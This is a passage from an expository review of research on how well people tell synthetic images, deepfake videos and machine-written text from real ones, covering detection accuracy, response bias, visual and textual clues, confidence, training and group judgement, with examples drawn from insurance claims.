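Viewers tested by Pocol and colleagues tended to judge images as real. They missed nearly half of the synthetic images and mistook 32% of the real photos for synthetic. Those tested by Högemann and colleagues tended to judge images as synthetic, so they missed fewer than a third of the synthetic images but wrongly doubted 41% of the real photos. Average accuracy was similar in the two studies, at 61% and 64%, so an insurer that looked only at the averages would not see that the second group would wrongly accuse more honest customers.

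In the later studies in the table, participants leaned less towards answering "real". People may have become more suspicious as synthetic images spread, but the five studies used different pictures, so they can't establish this. For example, the real photos in the study by Högemann and colleagues came from free stock-photo sites, and polished stock photos may look more artificial than snapshots.

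The same thing happens within SLED-1400. Participants were too suspicious of images of receipts and too trusting of images of damaged electronics, yet their accuracy was similar, at about 61% for receipts and 63% for electronics. A manager who saw only the accuracy figures might give staff the same advice about both.

### Ordinary viewing

All these tests asked people whether an image was real. Someone scrolling through a news feed usually isn't considering that question, so they may miss a flaw that would be obvious in a test. Pavão argues that accuracy would probably be lower at scrolling speed, because people judge most images online in a fraction of a second. Quick answers in his own study were close to chance, which is consistent with his argument, but he did not test unsuspecting viewers.

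Signal detection theory shows how much the missing warning could matter. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 images, 100 of them synthetic. Viewers who judged them as the SLED-1400 participants did would recognise about 65 of the synthetic images but would also mistake about 322 of the 900 real ones for synthetic. Few people would browse so suspiciously. Viewers who were equally good at telling the images apart but much less ready to say "synthetic" (c = +1) would recognise only about 27 synthetic images and mistake about 75 real ones for synthetic. The +1 is an assumption, and someone who never wonders whether an image is real will recognise none of the synthetic ones.

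A hit rate from a test is better read as the share of synthetic images people can spot when they are looking for them than as the share they notice in daily life. Warning the public that any image may be synthetic could raise the share they notice, but it would probably also make them doubt real photos more.

These tests also remove information that people ordinarily have, such as who posted an image, what the caption says and whether other sources show the same event. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about courts, which usually have testimony, other exhibits and a record of who has handled the evidence. A claims reviewer who can't recognise a synthetic image by eye can still ask for the original file, a second photo from another angle or the phone itself.

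## Which clues viewers use and how well they know their own accuracy

To recognise a synthetic image from the picture alone, a viewer must find something in it that a camera would not have recorded. Some clues are much more reliable than others, and people often use poor ones. Many are also overconfident in their answers, and a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to ask for a second photo.

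### Five kinds of flaw

For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 visitors to a public website. Visitors saw one picture at a time, called it real or AI-generated, and then learned the answer. The main set, which drew about 540,000 of the judgements, had 149 real photos of people and 450 synthetic images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers had generated more than 3,000 images and kept those that did not look synthetic at first glance.

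People recognised 76% of the synthetic images and 74% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.35. These figures exclude 72 images that more than 90% of people got right, so accuracy on the full set was higher.

The researchers sorted the flaws in synthetic images into five classes. They looked for each class in the 218 images that fewer than 80% of viewers had judged correctly, and compared the results with the reasons viewers gave in 34,675 comments.

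| Class of flaw | Example | Share of harder images | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | A backpack strap that merges into a denim jacket | 59% | 21% |
| Anatomical | A woman with an abnormally long neck | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, or the look of a film still | 39% | 30% |
| Violation of physics | Shadows that fall in different directions | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Two Japanese businessmen hugging at work | 6% | 4% |

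In their comments, viewers mostly mentioned bodies and faces, while the most common flaws in the harder images were in objects. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because the comments also cover easy images, where a mangled hand may have been the obvious thing to mention. The share of comments about each feature is also approximate, because GPT-3.5, an old language model, sorted them.

Viewers' average accuracy on harder images was almost the same for functional, anatomical and stylistic flaws, at 64% to 65%. But viewers were between 40% and 60% accurate on 33% of the images with a functional flaw, compared with 21% and 22% of the images in the other two classes. Functional flaws often sit away from the main subject, and viewers have to know what the object should look like to notice them. For example, 84% of viewers recognised a picture of three students with malformed fingers as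 synthetic, but only 54% recognised one whose main flaws were a lopsided tennis racket with slack strings and glitches in a shirt's pattern.

Some of these flaws have since become far less common, including distorted teeth, glasses that merge into the face, badly attached ears and backgrounds that bleed into hair, according to *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), a press release from the Australian National University. Functional flaws still occur. In 2026, Matthew Groh, one of Kamali's co-authors, asked ChatGPT for a picture of a man playing guitar with Bruce Springsteen. It looked convincing at first, but the inlays on the guitar's neck helped reveal that it was fake, according to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way*. One picture can't show how common such flaws still are, and researchers don't seem to have repeated the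 count with 2026 generators.

### Viewing time, type of scene and selection

In the SLED-1400 experiment, slow answers were less accurate than quick ones, but viewers chose how long to look. Kamali and colleagues instead set the time at random, and after a visitor's first five images their website showed each picture for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds or without a limit. People recognised 72% of synthetic images with one second, 77% with five, 80% with ten and 82% with twenty. Accuracy on real photos also rose from 72% with one second to 77% with five, but then levelled off.

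Looking for longer helps, at least up to 20 seconds. The extra time helped most with functional flaws, raising accuracy on images that contained one by 18 percentage points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 points for anatomical and stylistic flaws. Viewers recognised one synthetic image 27% of the time after one second and 70% after twenty.

Kamali and colleagues also conclude that synthetic images are easier to recognise when the scene is more complex, but their averages only partly support this. People recognised 72.7% of portraits, 77.2% of full-length pictures of one person, 76.2% of posed groups and 73.4% of candid groups. Candid groups were the most complex scenes but were barely easier than portraits. The difference is clearer among the most convincing images. A close-up against a blurred background gives viewers little to check, and 16% of portraits were in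 the hardest tenth of all images, compared with 3% of posed groups.

To measure the effect of human selection, the researchers reran the prompts for 39 of their chosen synthetic images at least 11 times each and kept every result. The chosen images were harder to recognise than 84% of the 482 new ones. Selection made the most difference for the most deceptive images. Accuracy on the new versions was 31 percentage points higher where only 30% to 50% of viewers had recognised the chosen image, but the difference was only 4 points where more than 80% had recognised it.

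In 18 of the 39 cases, the chosen image was also more convincing than the best of the new ones. In the other 21, at least one new version was about as convincing or more so, so a fraudster who made a dozen pictures and kept the best might match the researchers' work. But the fraudster would have to guess which picture was best, whereas the researchers knew from thousands of answers.

### Age and skin texture

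The study with the highest accuracy, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, also asked people which clues they had used. It began in August 2025 and recruited people through social media and online communities. Each person judged 20 portraits, half real and half made by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 to match real photos. Kim and colleagues reanalysed data from 1,667 participants and found an average accuracy of 85%, although accuracy varied widely with age.

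| Age | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20s | 88.5% |
| 30s | 87.7% |
| 40s | 80.5% |
| 50s | 71.8% |
| 60s | 65.9% |

Adults of every age showed little bias toward either answer (a criterion near zero), so the decline with age reflects a poorer ability to tell the two kinds of portrait apart. The 85% average is high partly because 1,298 of the 1,667 participants were in their twenties or thirties.

The decline was steeper on phones, at 0.61 percentage points per year of age, than on computers, at 0.23. A 40-year age difference therefore corresponds to a drop of about 24 points on phones and 9 on computers. Phones showed smaller pictures and nobody could zoom in, which may have made fine detail harder for older people to see. But people chose their own device, and few older people used a computer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. On phones, women in their sixties scored 16 points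 below men of the same age, a gap that did not appear on computers.

After the test, participants ticked the clues they had used. They most often chose a painting-like appearance (69%) and skin texture (65%), while 49% ticked intuition and 43% ticked the eyes. The original analysis of phone users linked texture, a painting-like look and intuition to higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues then reanalysed 1,465 responses from both devices, excluding those affected by a fault in the checklist and adjusting for age, sex and device. Of the nine visual clues, only texture was still associated with higher accuracy, by 3.8 percentage points. People who relied on the eyes or on abnormal text did worse.

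*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), which used other faces, also points to skin as a clue. In the study, 172 adults aged 18 to 30 saw 20 real faces and 20 generated by Adobe Firefly, each for 2.75 seconds. Participants were 65.5% accurate. Of the eight facial traits they could report using, only smoothness of skin was associated with higher accuracy.

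Neither study shows that telling people to look at skin would help them. People who see fine detail well may both notice texture and score highly, and people who can't find a flaw may rely on the eyes instead. Portraits seldom contain text, so people who ticked "abnormal text" as a clue may have been searching the background for help. The 3.8 points are also small compared with the 22.6-point difference between people in their twenties and those in their sixties.

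### Why synthetic faces can look more real than real ones

Some clues lead viewers to the wrong answer. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 White American adults 50 real White faces and 50 made by StyleGAN2, a GAN. Participants judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. Their average d′ was negative (−0.49), which means that they perceived a difference between the two kinds of face but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

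Miller and colleagues explain this with face-space theory, which treats every face as a point in a space with many dimensions. Typical faces lie near the centre and distinctive ones further out. A generator learns the most common patterns in its training photos, so its faces tend to fall near the centre. About 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were White, which should make its White faces especially typical. This fits data from an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid, in which people judged 69.5% of synthetic White faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of real White faces. For other faces, the two figures were about equal.

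In a second experiment, 610 people rated the same White faces on traits such as attractiveness and symmetry without knowing that some were synthetic. The synthetic faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones. In the first experiment, people had taken all three qualities as signs of a real human. They had used some other traits correctly, such as attractiveness, but the clues they misread influenced them more. A machine-learning model that used only the ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly, far more than people did.

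The effect seems to depend on the generator. Ivory and colleagues' participants called about 43% of the Firefly faces real, compared with 74% of the real ones. They also found the Firefly faces slightly more distinctive than the real faces, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues found. The results may differ because Firefly is a diffusion model or because this set included faces from several ethnic groups.

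### Confidence and accuracy

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026), a study from UNSW Sydney and ANU, tested 36 of them and 89 other volunteers. Everyone judged 200 White faces, half of them synthetic, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers had removed images with obvious flaws. Super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the other volunteers 50.7%, according to *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026).

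Super-recognisers tended to judge very average faces to be synthetic, and averageness was usually a reliable clue in this set. The other volunteers missed this clue and often assumed that older-looking faces were real. ANU reports that participants were generally confident in their ability even when their results did not justify it. Confident answers were more likely to be right only among super-recognisers.

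A larger study, *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 283 super-recognisers and 381 other people. Untrained super-recognisers identified synthetic faces only at chance level, and typical viewers did worse than chance, according to Scimex's *'Super-recognisers' could be trained to better spot AI-generated faces*.

Miller and colleagues report an even worse relationship between confidence and accuracy. People who made more errors on synthetic faces were more confident (a correlation of 0.39), but people who made more errors on real faces were less confident (−0.24). Confident people may have answered "human" more often, which produces more errors on synthetic faces and fewer on real ones. The first correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the least accurate people were the most confident. A measure that accounts for this tendency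 gives better evidence. By that measure, 51% of participants both judged the faces poorly and had little sense of which of their answers were right.

In other studies, confidence was related to accuracy. In the portrait study, people who rated their detection ability more highly tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38. Part of this came from age, since older people were both less confident and less accurate. The correlation compares people with one another, so it doesn't show whether anyone knew which of their own answers were wrong. Ivory and colleagues tested that and found that confidence in answers about faces averaged 3.83 out of 5 for right answers and 3.51 for wrong ones. The AUC for using confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.59, where chance is 0.5.

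A person can be overconfident and still be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and a detector's confidence scores can show the same pattern. Suppose a viewer judges 100 photos, says "sure" or "not sure" each time, and gets 65 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 45 | 18 | 71% |
| "Not sure" | 20 | 17 | 54% |

This viewer's confidence has an AUC of 0.59, the same as the average that Ivory and colleagues found. The "sure" answers are clearly more often correct than the others. But if "sure" means 95% certain to this viewer, the viewer is overconfident by 24 percentage points on those answers. A manager could reasonably send the "not sure" photos for a second check, but the "sure" answers are still wrong too often to treat as settled.

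Some studies used harder faces than others, which may explain much of the disagreement between them. In signal detection theory, people feel confident when an image looks very real or very synthetic to them. If those impressions are partly accurate, as with the Firefly faces (d′ of 0.85), confident answers will be right more often than hesitant ones. If the impressions are no better than chance, as for the volunteers who scored 50.7%, confident answers will be right about as often as hesitant ones. If the impressions tend to be wrong, as with the StyleGAN2 faces, the most confident answers will be wrong most often.

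Confidence also reflects a person's general self-assurance. Ivory and colleagues tested the same people on synthetic voices and found that those who were confident about faces were usually confident about voices too. Confidence in judging faces explained 66% of the variation in confidence in judging voices, but skill at judging faces explained only about 2% of the variation in skill at judging voices. A colleague's confident manner is therefore poor evidence that they are good at this task.

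### Specialists and images from their own field

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries. They first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had made some of them. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some of the X-rays were synthetic, they told real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75%, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%.

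The first result is a rare measurement of what people notice when nobody has warned them, but it is rough, since 41% of 17 people is seven. Diagnostic skill did not help the others notice the synthetic images. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic X-rays. A radiologist can correctly read a convincing fracture in a synthetic X-ray without realising that the image is synthetic. Years of experience made no difference either, though specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. The synthetic images often looked too perfect, with unnaturally straight spines and very smooth bones, similar to the smooth skin in synthetic portraits.

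Images from newer generators are harder to detect. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones from OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), two experienced neuroradiologists judged 75 real and 75 synthetic MRI images.

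| Viewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists, chest X-rays | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| First neuroradiologist, MRI | 17.3% | 20.0% | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Second neuroradiologist, MRI | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.2 | +0.9 |

The chest radiologists could tell the images apart fairly well, but they needed strong evidence before calling an X-ray synthetic, so they missed more than half of the synthetic ones. The neuroradiologists also tended to call images real, and they could barely tell the two kinds apart. Similarly, 16 radiologists in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025) rated real brain scans as only slightly more real than synthetic ones.

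Radiologists' tendency to judge images real makes sense at work, where nearly every scan is genuine. It lowered their accuracy in the chest X-ray test, where four in five images were synthetic and the radiologists did not know that. They classified about 55% of the images correctly, but their balanced accuracy, which gives real and synthetic images equal weight, was 69%.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of giving the generator a real image to start from. For half of the synthetic X-rays, the model received only a written description of the patient and the disease. For the other half, it also received a normal X-ray from a person of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it. The radiologists recognised 56% of the synthetic X-rays made from a description alone and 34% of those that started from a real X-ray. A fraudster who gave a generator a photo of an undamaged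 phone and asked for a cracked screen might gain a similar advantage, although phone photos may contain different clues from X-rays.

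## Whether training and group judgement help

An insurer whose reviewers miss synthetic photos could train the reviewers or ask several people to judge each doubtful photo. Both measures can reduce errors, but they can also replace missed synthetic photos with real photos wrongly judged to be synthetic.

Training can improve people's ability to tell synthetic images from real ones (d′), or it can shift their criterion (c) so that they say "synthetic" more readily. Suppose a course only made a viewer more suspicious. They might then correctly label 81 of 100 synthetic images instead of 45, but also mislabel 55 of 100 real ones as synthetic instead of 19. A test that used only synthetic images would show a 36-point gain, even though the viewer had become no better at telling the two apart.

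Actual courses often have both effects. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on synthetic faces by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered it on real faces by 5. With changes of that size, an insurer that received 10,000 photos, 100 of them synthetic, would catch about 20 more synthetic photos and wrongly flag 495 more real ones.

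### The trial with intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues trained 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online session with an expert, and then judged 40 more, which gave 2,544 usable judgements. The session illustrated the five classes of visual flaw with 50 synthetic images and seven real ones. The real images had faults such as compression marks and were included to teach analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is synthetic.

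The test used 47 real photos, each paired with a synthetic image of a similar subject, pose and setting, plus three more synthetic images. The researchers divided the images into two sets. Some analysts saw set A before the training and set B after it, and the others saw the sets in the reverse order, so the researchers could compare trained and untrained analysts on the same images.

The paper reports that training raised analysts' accuracy from 72% by 9 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4). The reported gain was 14.2 points for real images (0.7 to 27.7) and 4 points for synthetic ones (−5.8 to 13.8). On these figures, the training mainly made analysts less likely to mistake real images for synthetic ones.

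However, the figures don't measure the effect of training. Accuracy rose from 72% to 73% among analysts who started with set A, and from 68% to 78% among those who started with set B. The reported 9 points are the difference between these two rises. Both groups received the training, so that difference mostly reflects how much easier set A was. The effect of training is the average of the two rises, about 5.5 points. The same calculation gives the following approximate figures for the paper's other results.

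| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75.5% | +5.5 (2 to 9) |
| Real | 64% | 67% | +3 (−4 to 10) |
| Synthetic | 77.5% | 85.5% | +8 (3 to 13) |

The paper's signal detection analysis supports this reading. The analysts got better at telling real and synthetic images apart (d′ rose by 0.36, p = 0.003), while their response bias, c, moved by −0.12, slightly towards "synthetic" but not significantly. If accuracy had risen by 14 points on real images and only 4 on synthetic ones, c would have moved towards "real". There is no clear sign that training made the analysts worse at recognising real photos, but the trial doesn't establish that it makes people less likely to doubt them.

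The trial had no group that took both tests without training, so practice may explain part of the gain, although viewers in the SLED-1400 experiment did not improve with practice. Five of the test images, four of them synthetic, also appeared in the training slides. If those four were of average difficulty, remembering them perfectly would explain only about 2 of the 8 points gained on synthetic images. The gain therefore carried over to new images, but the trial did not test other generators or whether the gain lasted. The training and the test both used images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, and the analysts took the second test straight after the session.

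### Five minutes of training, a few examples, or feedback

Gray and four other psychologists tested a much shorter course, lasting about five minutes, in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Participants saw six synthetic faces with their flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth. They then judged ten practice faces with feedback and saw the flawed faces again. The researchers compared trained people with a separate untrained sample.

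Among ordinary viewers, the hit rate was 31% without training and 51% with it. Much of that difference came from a greater willingness to call faces synthetic, as response bias (c) fell from +0.34 to about zero. Their sensitivity (d′) rose only from −0.49 to −0.07, so trained viewers no longer found synthetic faces more real than real ones but were only guessing. With training, super-recognisers went from guessing (a d′ of 0.02) to a modest ability (0.74).

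A second experiment showed a real and a synthetic face side by side, so a general tendency to answer "synthetic" couldn't improve accuracy. Ordinary viewers were 48% accurate with training and 42% without it, while super-recognisers were 64% accurate with training and 54% without it. The training therefore taught people something, or at least made them look more carefully, since trained people took nearly twice as long to judge single faces. The synthetic test faces were new but came from the same generator as the training faces, StyleGAN3, and participants weren't tested again later.

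In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people on RRDataset, which includes images degraded by passing through several messaging and social media apps, or by being scanned or photographed from a print or screen. Participants judged 120 images, looked at a few examples from the same collection, and took the test again. Accuracy rose from 42.07% to 55.86% on synthetic images and from 77.54% to 81.92% on real ones.

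With everyday scenes, nearly all the improvement on synthetic images came from the degraded versions. Accuracy rose from 47% to 66% on forwarded images and from 42% to 63% on scanned or re-photographed ones, but only from 65% to 66% on originals. The examples may have taught people which oddities come from forwarding or scanning an image, which would help a claims reviewer, who often receives forwarded photos. But there was no comparison group, and people may have remembered the images. The paper reports 240 test images in total, 120 for each of its two groups of participants, which suggests that each group judged the same images twice.

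In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) deliberately showed people the same videos twice. The 110 participants judged 40 videos, half of them deepfakes (videos with a faked face or voice), and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged the same 40 videos in a new order, and accuracy rose from 63.30% to 67.98%. When they repeated the procedure with a second collection, accuracy rose from 59.52% to 68.16%. In both collections, people missed fewer fakes the second time, while the rate at which they mistook real videos for fakes hardly changed.

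These gains are small for people who had already seen the answers. They corrected 44% of their initial errors in one collection and 51% in the other, but they also changed 18% and 20% of their right answers to wrong ones. Feedback on the first collection did not obviously help on the second, where people were less accurate at the start, though those videos may have been harder.

The table shows how d′ and c changed in each experiment. The changes in the last three rows were calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates.

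| Training | Change in d′ | Change in c | Were the test images or videos new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, 30-minute session | +0.36 | −0.12 | All but five |
| Five-minute face training, ordinary viewers | +0.42 | −0.35 | Yes |
| Five-minute face training, super-recognisers | +0.71 | −0.34 | Yes |
| RRDataset examples | +0.50 | −0.10 | Apparently not |
| Video feedback, first collection | +0.23 | −0.14 | No |
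| Video feedback, second collection | +0.45 | −0.15 | No |

In every row, people became better at the test and more likely to answer "synthetic". All but the analysts had leaned towards "real" beforehand, so the extra suspicion brought them closer to neutral and helped on tests where half the items were synthetic. At a claims desk where nearly every photo is genuine, the same shift could do more harm than good.

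### Later dates and newer generators

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes an experiment that tested whether training lasts. The researchers assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of five short courses: written tips, the same tips with pictures, a game of spotting errors, practice with feedback, or an explanation of how image generators work. Everyone judged 15 images and, two weeks later, a different set. The researchers report gains of up to 13 percentage points on synthetic images with no loss of trust in real ones. That figure is the best result among the courses, so it doesn't show how much a typical course achieves or how much of the gain lasts. The face-training paper also cites an experiment by Seabrooke and colleagues in which the effect lasted at least 20 days.

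Newer generators are a greater problem, because most of these courses teach people to look for particular flaws. Research on morphed passport photos, which blend two people's faces, shows that such training can fail when the flaws disappear. According to the face-training paper, training worked when the morphs still had blurred hair and jawlines. When other researchers removed such marks and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, training had no effect. An insurer that trains its staff would need to retest them on images from current generators, mixed with real photos.

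### When a majority vote helps

Pooling several people's answers cancels out errors when different people misjudge different images. If each viewer has a 65% chance of being right on every photo and judges independently, a majority of five will be right 76% of the time and a majority of 25 will be right 94% of the time.

Some photos are harder to judge than others, though. Suppose instead that 80% of viewers are right about each of seven photos in ten, but only 30% are right about each of the other three, perhaps because those fakes contain no visible flaw. The average viewer is still right 65% of the time, but voting helps much less.

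| How errors fall | One viewer | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every photo equally hard | 65% | 76% | 94% |
| Three photos in ten fool most viewers | 65% | 71% | 70% |

On the three deceptive photos, a larger group is more likely to be wrong because the vote follows the majority's belief. This could explain the mixed results for synthetic faces that the face-training paper cites. One experiment found that crowds did better than individuals, while another found no advantage for ordinary viewers. Viewers who believe that an average-looking face must be real will outvote the few who know that it may not be.

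In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) found both effects in crowd judgements of videos. They took 12 real and 36 manipulated videos from each of two collections and had ten online workers judge each video. Ties counted as "real".

| | Individual judgements | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos called manipulated, both collections | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| Manipulated videos missed, AV-Deepfake1M | 54.7% | 72.2% |
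| Manipulated videos missed, Trusted Media Challenge | 36.7% | 44.4% |

Different workers doubted different real videos, so voting removed most of the false alarms. Many of the missed fakes fooled most workers, and voting made misses more frequent. For example, workers missed 58% of the Trusted Media Challenge fakes in which both sound and picture had been changed. The 8.3% is only one of 12 real videos, so the size of the drop in false alarms is uncertain.

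The number of votes needed to flag an item works like a criterion. Flagging a video when three workers in ten doubt it would catch more fakes than a majority rule, but would also raise more false alarms. Soprano and colleagues gave more weight to workers who had done well on other videos. Misses fell to 63.9% and 33.3%, but false alarms rose to 25.0% and 16.7%.

### An online community

Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI discuss whether images and videos are real, so they can learn from each other as well as vote. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied 285 posts whose submitters already knew the answer. After 12 hours, a bot summarised the community's opinion and then revealed the answer the submitter had supplied. The community judged 72.3% of the posts correctly. It missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated items and wrongly called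 55 of the 166 real ones (a third) AI-generated.

Over the year, the forum became more likely to call items AI-generated. The odds that it would mislabel a real item this way rose by about 16% a month, and its accuracy on AI-generated items seemed to improve at a similar rate. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, although the paper's introduction describes a decline. This looks like a change in criterion, with little or no change in d′, the measure of how well the forum could tell real items from AI-generated ones.

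Larger discussions were sometimes more accurate. Elmas counted each comment that gave a reason as a vote. The majority was right on 85% of the 27 posts with four or more such comments, but on only 45% of the 20 posts with three. Nine of the 11 errors in the smaller discussions were real photos judged fake, which took only two people. With so few posts, the difference is only suggestive, and posts that attract many explanations may also be easier to judge.

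A group can also help because one member finds evidence that the others lack. Only 3.9% of the individual comments that gave reasons traced an item to its source, for example with a reverse image search, but 20.6% of the bot's later summaries mentioned such evidence. Most of those summaries came from posts whose submitters did not know the answer, where people were free to post links. An original photo with a date and a photographer's name can settle a case that ten people could not settle by looking. To get both benefits, reviewers could each record a verdict before talking, so that they don't copy one another's mistakes, and then share what they have found about the image's source.

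## How well people recognise machine-written text

The photo in an insurance claim usually comes with a written account of the damage, which a language model could have produced. A physical error, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way, can reveal that a photo is synthetic. A reviewer can't check the written account this way, because a person could have written almost any sentence that a model can write. The clues in text are mostly differences in frequency, such as words that models use more often than people do.

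Such clues add up only over longer texts. Suppose a model is 1.2 times as likely as a person to write each sentence in a text. If the sentences were independent, five would give a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and twenty would give about 38. Real sentences add less evidence, because a person who writes formally tends to do so throughout. A message of two or three sentences may contain almost no evidence of whether a model wrote it.

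### Untrained readers

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested 780 people on stories, news articles and recipes, cut to little more than 100 words. Readers were 57.9% accurate with text from OpenAI's GPT-2 but only 49.9% with text from its successor, GPT-3. They called about 36% of the GPT-3 texts machine-written, and about 35% of the human ones. In the GPT-3 test, about half of the answers were "definitely" human or machine-written, much the same as with GPT-2, although accuracy was lower.

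Readers commented on spelling, grammar and style more than on content. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine.

The researchers also gave 1,170 other people one of three kinds of short training: written advice, three practice texts with answers, or three pairs of human and machine texts. The practice texts worked best, raising accuracy to 55%. The hit rate rose to about 50% and the false-alarm rate to about 39%, so readers became slightly better at telling the texts apart but also more likely to call any text machine-written, a shift also seen after training on images. The gain in accuracy was not significant for stories, news or recipes alone.

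Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied the clues people use to judge whether a text is machine-written. In six experiments, 4,600 people read profiles like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%, and neither payment for right answers nor immediate feedback raised it noticeably. But readers agreed with one another more often than they would by chance, which suggests that they shared some wrong ideas about machine-written text.

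| Clue in the profile | What readers took it to suggest | What it suggested in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A person |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | A person |
| First-person pronouns or family topics | A person | Neither |

Readers could have identified the source of profiles more accurately by using fewer clues. A rule based only on whether other people had marked a profile as nonsensical or repetitive identified the source 58.8% of the time.

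Shared mistakes also make readers easy to fool. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles readers would take for human, then used it to choose among AI-generated profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of the chosen profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of profiles that people had written. The software predicted individual judgements with only about 58% accuracy, but that was enough to select AI profiles that readers took for human more often than human-written ones, without any improvement to the language model.

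Readers may also take a doubtful claim as a sign that a machine wrote the text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which used GPT-4o and older or smaller models, people recognised 58.6% of the false machine-written items but only 44.6% of the true ones.

### People who often write with language models

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who were far better. The researchers hired nine people to judge non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words, and paired each human article with an AI article that had the same title and subtitle. Five of the nine often used language models for writing or editing, and the other four used them rarely, never, or only for other purposes. All nine judged the first 60 articles, and the five frequent users went on to judge 300 in all.

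| First 60 articles | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four other readers | 57% | 52% | 4.0 |
| Five frequent users | 93% | 3% | 4.4 |

The frequent users' majority vote misclassified only one of the 300 articles, which was written by AI. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

In their explanations, the frequent users most often mentioned vocabulary (53%), such as "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure came next (36%), such as lists of exactly three things or the pattern "it's not just this, it's that". They also cited faultless grammar, a lack of originality, and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. One noticed that the models reused the same names for invented people. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other four readers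 often relied on misleading clues. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and believed that people write more grammatically than models do.

Paraphrasing the AI articles didn't help them pass as human. The majority was right on all 60 articles in that test, and individual hit rates ranged from 87% to 100%. The frequent users cited typical AI vocabulary even more often than before, so the paraphrasing may have added more of it.

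A harder test used o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model that was new at the time. The researchers gave it a guide to the clues the frequent users relied on and told it to avoid them. The majority was again right on all 60 articles, but one of the five recognised none of the AI articles. That person had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. The other four looked for different clues, so this person's mistakes did not change the majority vote.

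These results are consistent with the earlier ones. The four other readers were close to chance on the same articles that the frequent users judged almost perfectly, so the articles did contain clues for people who knew them. A few such people would barely change a sample's average. If 5% of a sample were 95% accurate and everyone else guessed, average accuracy would be about 52%.

The texts had changed as well. GPT-3 continued a few sample texts in the same style, while later chatbots write in patterns that regular users learn to recognise. The articles were also much longer than the passages Clark and colleagues used. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, few people had read enough machine-written text to learn its patterns.

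Results from five people can't show how common it is to recognise machine-written text this accurately, or whether using language models produces the skill. The researchers found one very accurate reader by chance and then recruited four with similar backgrounds, who may already have been careful readers. All five were native English speakers judging articles from American publications.

### Lecturers, admissions officers and peer reviewers

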